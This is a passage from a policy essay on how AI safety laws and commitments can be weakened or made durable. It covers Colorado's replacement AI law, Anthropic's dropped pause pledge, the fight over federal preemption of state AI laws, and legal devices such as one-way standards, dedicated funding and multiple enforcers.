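The change was partly a retreat, but the new law gives people a right to correct wrong data and, in some cases, to have a person with real authority review the decision. It also has no exemption for small businesses, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senate majority leader and a sponsor of the replacement, told CBS News that the original had been "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Because the delays came before the original law's start date, companies never had to comply with it, and the state never found out how well it worked.

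Anthropic reversed its pause commitment without needing a legislature to act. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

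Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers continued and set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one firm could not meet some of the highest security requirements without government help. The new policy commits the company to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports, and separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

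Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, saw value in the added reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Critics also objected that competition was the pressure the pledge was supposed to withstand. A promise to stop gives the public little protection if the developer can drop it once stopping becomes expensive.

Anthropic's argument about competitors supports putting the duty in law more than it supports having no duty, because a statute would apply to all American developers at once. But a federal halt would still leave foreign developers free to continue, and legislators under pressure to relax it would hear the same argument made about China instead of OpenAI.

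### The dispute over preemption

In 2025, supporters of preemption put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which the Senate could pass without the usual 60 votes. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The administration then tried to achieve much of the same result without Congress.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. The Department of Commerce was to list the laws it considered onerous, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting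 state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state law on its own.

An administration can still affect state law without that power. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate majority leader to oppose a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in a primary four months later and plans to reintroduce it.

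The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given preemption a statutory basis. For three years, it would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the draft would cover the three state frontier laws, California's rule on publishing summaries of training data, and parts of California's watermarking law.

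Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expected courts to extend preemption further. After Congress barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. By the same logic, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could obey it only by training their models differently. Bullock thought that the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had introduced, but that its preemption of state laws would make the draft harmful overall. States pass AI laws much more easily than Congress does, so blocking them might leave the country with a framework designed for the risks of 2026. A group of 203 legislators from 42 states also opposed the freeze.

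Section 9(b) of the July bill is narrower, barring only "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It does not bar state rules on the use of AI, the protection of minors or government purchasing. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in comments carried by Capitol Releases. The word "new" could be read to exclude laws already in force, although Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office meant the clause to cover the three existing frontier statutes.

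The industry argues that companies should have one set of rules. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) points to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data needed to do it. Small companies would bear proportionately more of the cost. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption and rests on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have frontier safety statutes. Those statutes burden only the largest developers much, and they are similar enough that these developers could probably comply with all three through one program.

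Trahan's revision of 19 November 2026 changes the clause to floor preemption, under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Someone would still have to decide which laws are weaker. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure people, while the federal act allows 72 hours and also covers near misses. The state law is stronger on speed but weaker on coverage, so a court that compared the two laws as a whole could strike down the faster deadline. ARI would compare them duty by duty, so a developer would report injuries within 24 hours and near misses within 72.

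The elections made a broad federal ban on state AI laws much less likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that state laws will continue to set the baseline for compliance, because Democratic proposals mostly treat federal rules as a minimum. But the president could veto a bill with floor preemption, and he has asked for the opposite. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that his December order and the litigation task force also remain in place. Most likely, then, state laws will stay in force in 2027, the Department of Justice will keep challenging some of them, and no federal statute will settle the matter.

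### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argues that passing a reform rarely settles its future, because the groups that lost usually stay organized and come back when public attention has moved on. A reform lasts if it changes who those groups are or what they have invested.

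Airline deregulation in 1978 led to the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency airlines had used to protect their routes and fares, and new airlines built their businesses around open competition. Few companies still wanted the old system back, and there was no agency to run it. The 1986 tax reform removed many special deductions but left in place Congress's tax committees and the lobbyists who dealt with them. Congress steadily added new deductions over the next two decades. A 1996 farm law was supposed to phase out subsidies tied to prices, but when crop prices fell, Congress voted emergency payments starting in 1998 and brought back price-linked support in 2002.

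*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), by Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, distinguishes formal entrenchment, such as a rule that requires a supermajority, from functional entrenchment, in which a law changes the political balance so that fewer people with power want to reverse it. The rule against binding later legislatures, stated in *Fletcher v. Peck*, limits only the formal kind. *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that this rule is mistaken, since legislatures already constrain their successors by signing contracts and creating debts. Courts have kept the rule, but they do enforce contracts. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress withdrew accounting privileges that regulators had promised to buyers of failing savings banks.

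On this account, an escalation clause starts at a disadvantage. Companies hire staff and build systems to meet its disclosure duties from the beginning, but a dormant mandate costs them nothing and nobody's job depends on it. When the trigger is met, a few companies face a large and sudden cost, while the people the mandate protects are numerous and unorganized. The clause is therefore easiest to attack when it is first triggered, as with the cuts to doctors' fees.

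Drafters can reduce this disadvantage by requiring some preparation before any trigger is met. For example, they could require a developer to maintain a tested way of shutting down its models and to have an outside examiner under contract. The examiners would then have an interest in keeping the law, and the developer would already have paid part of the cost of complying with the mandate.

### Remedies that can slow a reversal

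The best example of firms defending a rule they once fought is EPA's 2012 limit on mercury from power plants. Utilities had fought the rule in court, but in 2018 they asked EPA to keep it because they had spent more than $18 billion to comply and wanted to recover the money from customers. In 2020 EPA withdrew its finding that regulation was "appropriate and necessary" but kept the limits in force, so for a few years the utilities' investments protected the limits better than the legal finding did.

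Suppose an AI security rule costs a developer $80 million to install and $20 million a year to run. Before the developer complies, repeal would save it $180 million over five years. Once it has complied, repeal would save it only $100 million and would let a new competitor avoid the $80 million. The developer may then prefer to keep the rule. This reasoning applies to rules that require secure buildings or testing systems, but not to a halt, because a halt's cost is mostly lost sales, which the developer recovers as soon as the halt ends.

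Self-executing defaults protect best against an official who refuses to make a finding, but legislators can still override them, either one year at a time, as with Medicare, or by moving the start date, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. A default is more likely to survive if its first effect is small. Congress would find it harder to justify emergency legislation to block a compulsory outside examination than to block a halt that took a popular product away from millions of users.

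ARI's rule against reducing the public's margin of safety resembles a rule for household appliances that a court has enforced. Congress barred the Department of Energy from weakening efficiency standards it had already issued. In 2001 the department published a stricter standard for air conditioners, then tried under a new administration to replace it with a weaker one, and a federal appeals court stopped it in 2004. This is good evidence that a one-way rule can survive a change of president. But a laboratory can measure an air conditioner's efficiency as a single number, whereas ARI's regulator would have to show that a new set of AI safeguards was at least as safe as the old one. A regulator that wanted weaker standards could claim that they were at least as safe, and a court might defer to that technical judgement.

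Dedicated funding, which ARI also wants, protects an office from annual budget fights. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve for this reason, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director declined to request any money for the next quarter, and in July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. The cut needed only a simple majority because it was in the budget bill from which the Senate had removed the AI moratorium. An AI statute could set the fees that developers pay and require the regulator to collect and spend them, so that a court could at least order a reluctant director to do so.

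A law with several enforcers can still be enforced when one of them loses interest. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law and that individuals cannot sue under it. One elected official could therefore leave it unenforced. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could enforce the law if federal officials did not. Democrats won that office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to Lau and colleagues, which gives a federal law more potential enforcers who do not answer to the president. But if state attorneys general have to wait for federal rules before they can opt in, one unwilling federal office can block them all by not issuing the rules.

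State law is the only fallback that would survive full federal repeal, provided that federal preemption ends at the same time or only ever covered weaker state laws. It also protects against the noise problem, in which the federal standard stays on paper and blocks newer ones. But states can be pressured just as Congress can. Colorado gave up its mandates while facing lawsuits from a developer and the federal government, and Utah's bill failed after one letter. The fallback is stronger when several large states have similar laws, because a developer gains little from defeating one of them.

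A mandate set by agency rule can also be easier to reverse than one written into the statute. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities if the president signs, and the agency may not then issue a rule that is substantially the same. A new administration with a friendly Congress could therefore remove a safeguard that the previous regulator finished in its last months, and stop a later regulator from restoring it. This procedure would not apply to a minimum safeguard in the statute.

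### The price of being hard to reverse

All these remedies would protect a bad clause as well as a good one. The Medicare formula deserved repeal because it penalized careful doctors along with wasteful ones, and Congress passed 17 laws postponing it partly because it was hard to replace. A one-way AI standard could cause a similar problem. If a regulator required developers to keep all model weights in one secure building, and researchers later found that splitting them between two sites was safer, the rule against backsliding would help anyone contesting the change. ARI's blueprint would permit the change, but a regulator that expected a lawsuit about margins might still avoid making it.

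A power that is hard to repeal can also be used by later officials whom its drafters do not trust. The Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, warns that a government with wide latitude to shut down models could use it against companies whose models produce content it dislikes. The institute wants the law to set a clear, largely objective threshold and require the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. It accepts that these limits would also slow the response to a real emergency. The limits are even more valuable in a law that is hard to repeal, because several administrations will use it.

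One way to reduce the conflict is to let the regulator remove any technical requirement, but only by replacing it. The old requirement would stay in force until the new one took effect and an outside body had tested both. A regulator that found a better method could adopt it within months, while one that only wanted less regulation would have to produce a substitute that passed. Congress could still repeal the whole arrangement, but some parts should be easier for it to repeal than others. Keeping a reporting duty that is no longer useful wastes some of developers' staff time each year, whereas keeping a halt after the danger has passed denies people the benefits of a safe model. A halt therefore needs to expire soon and be quick to lift, even in a statute whose other duties have no end date.
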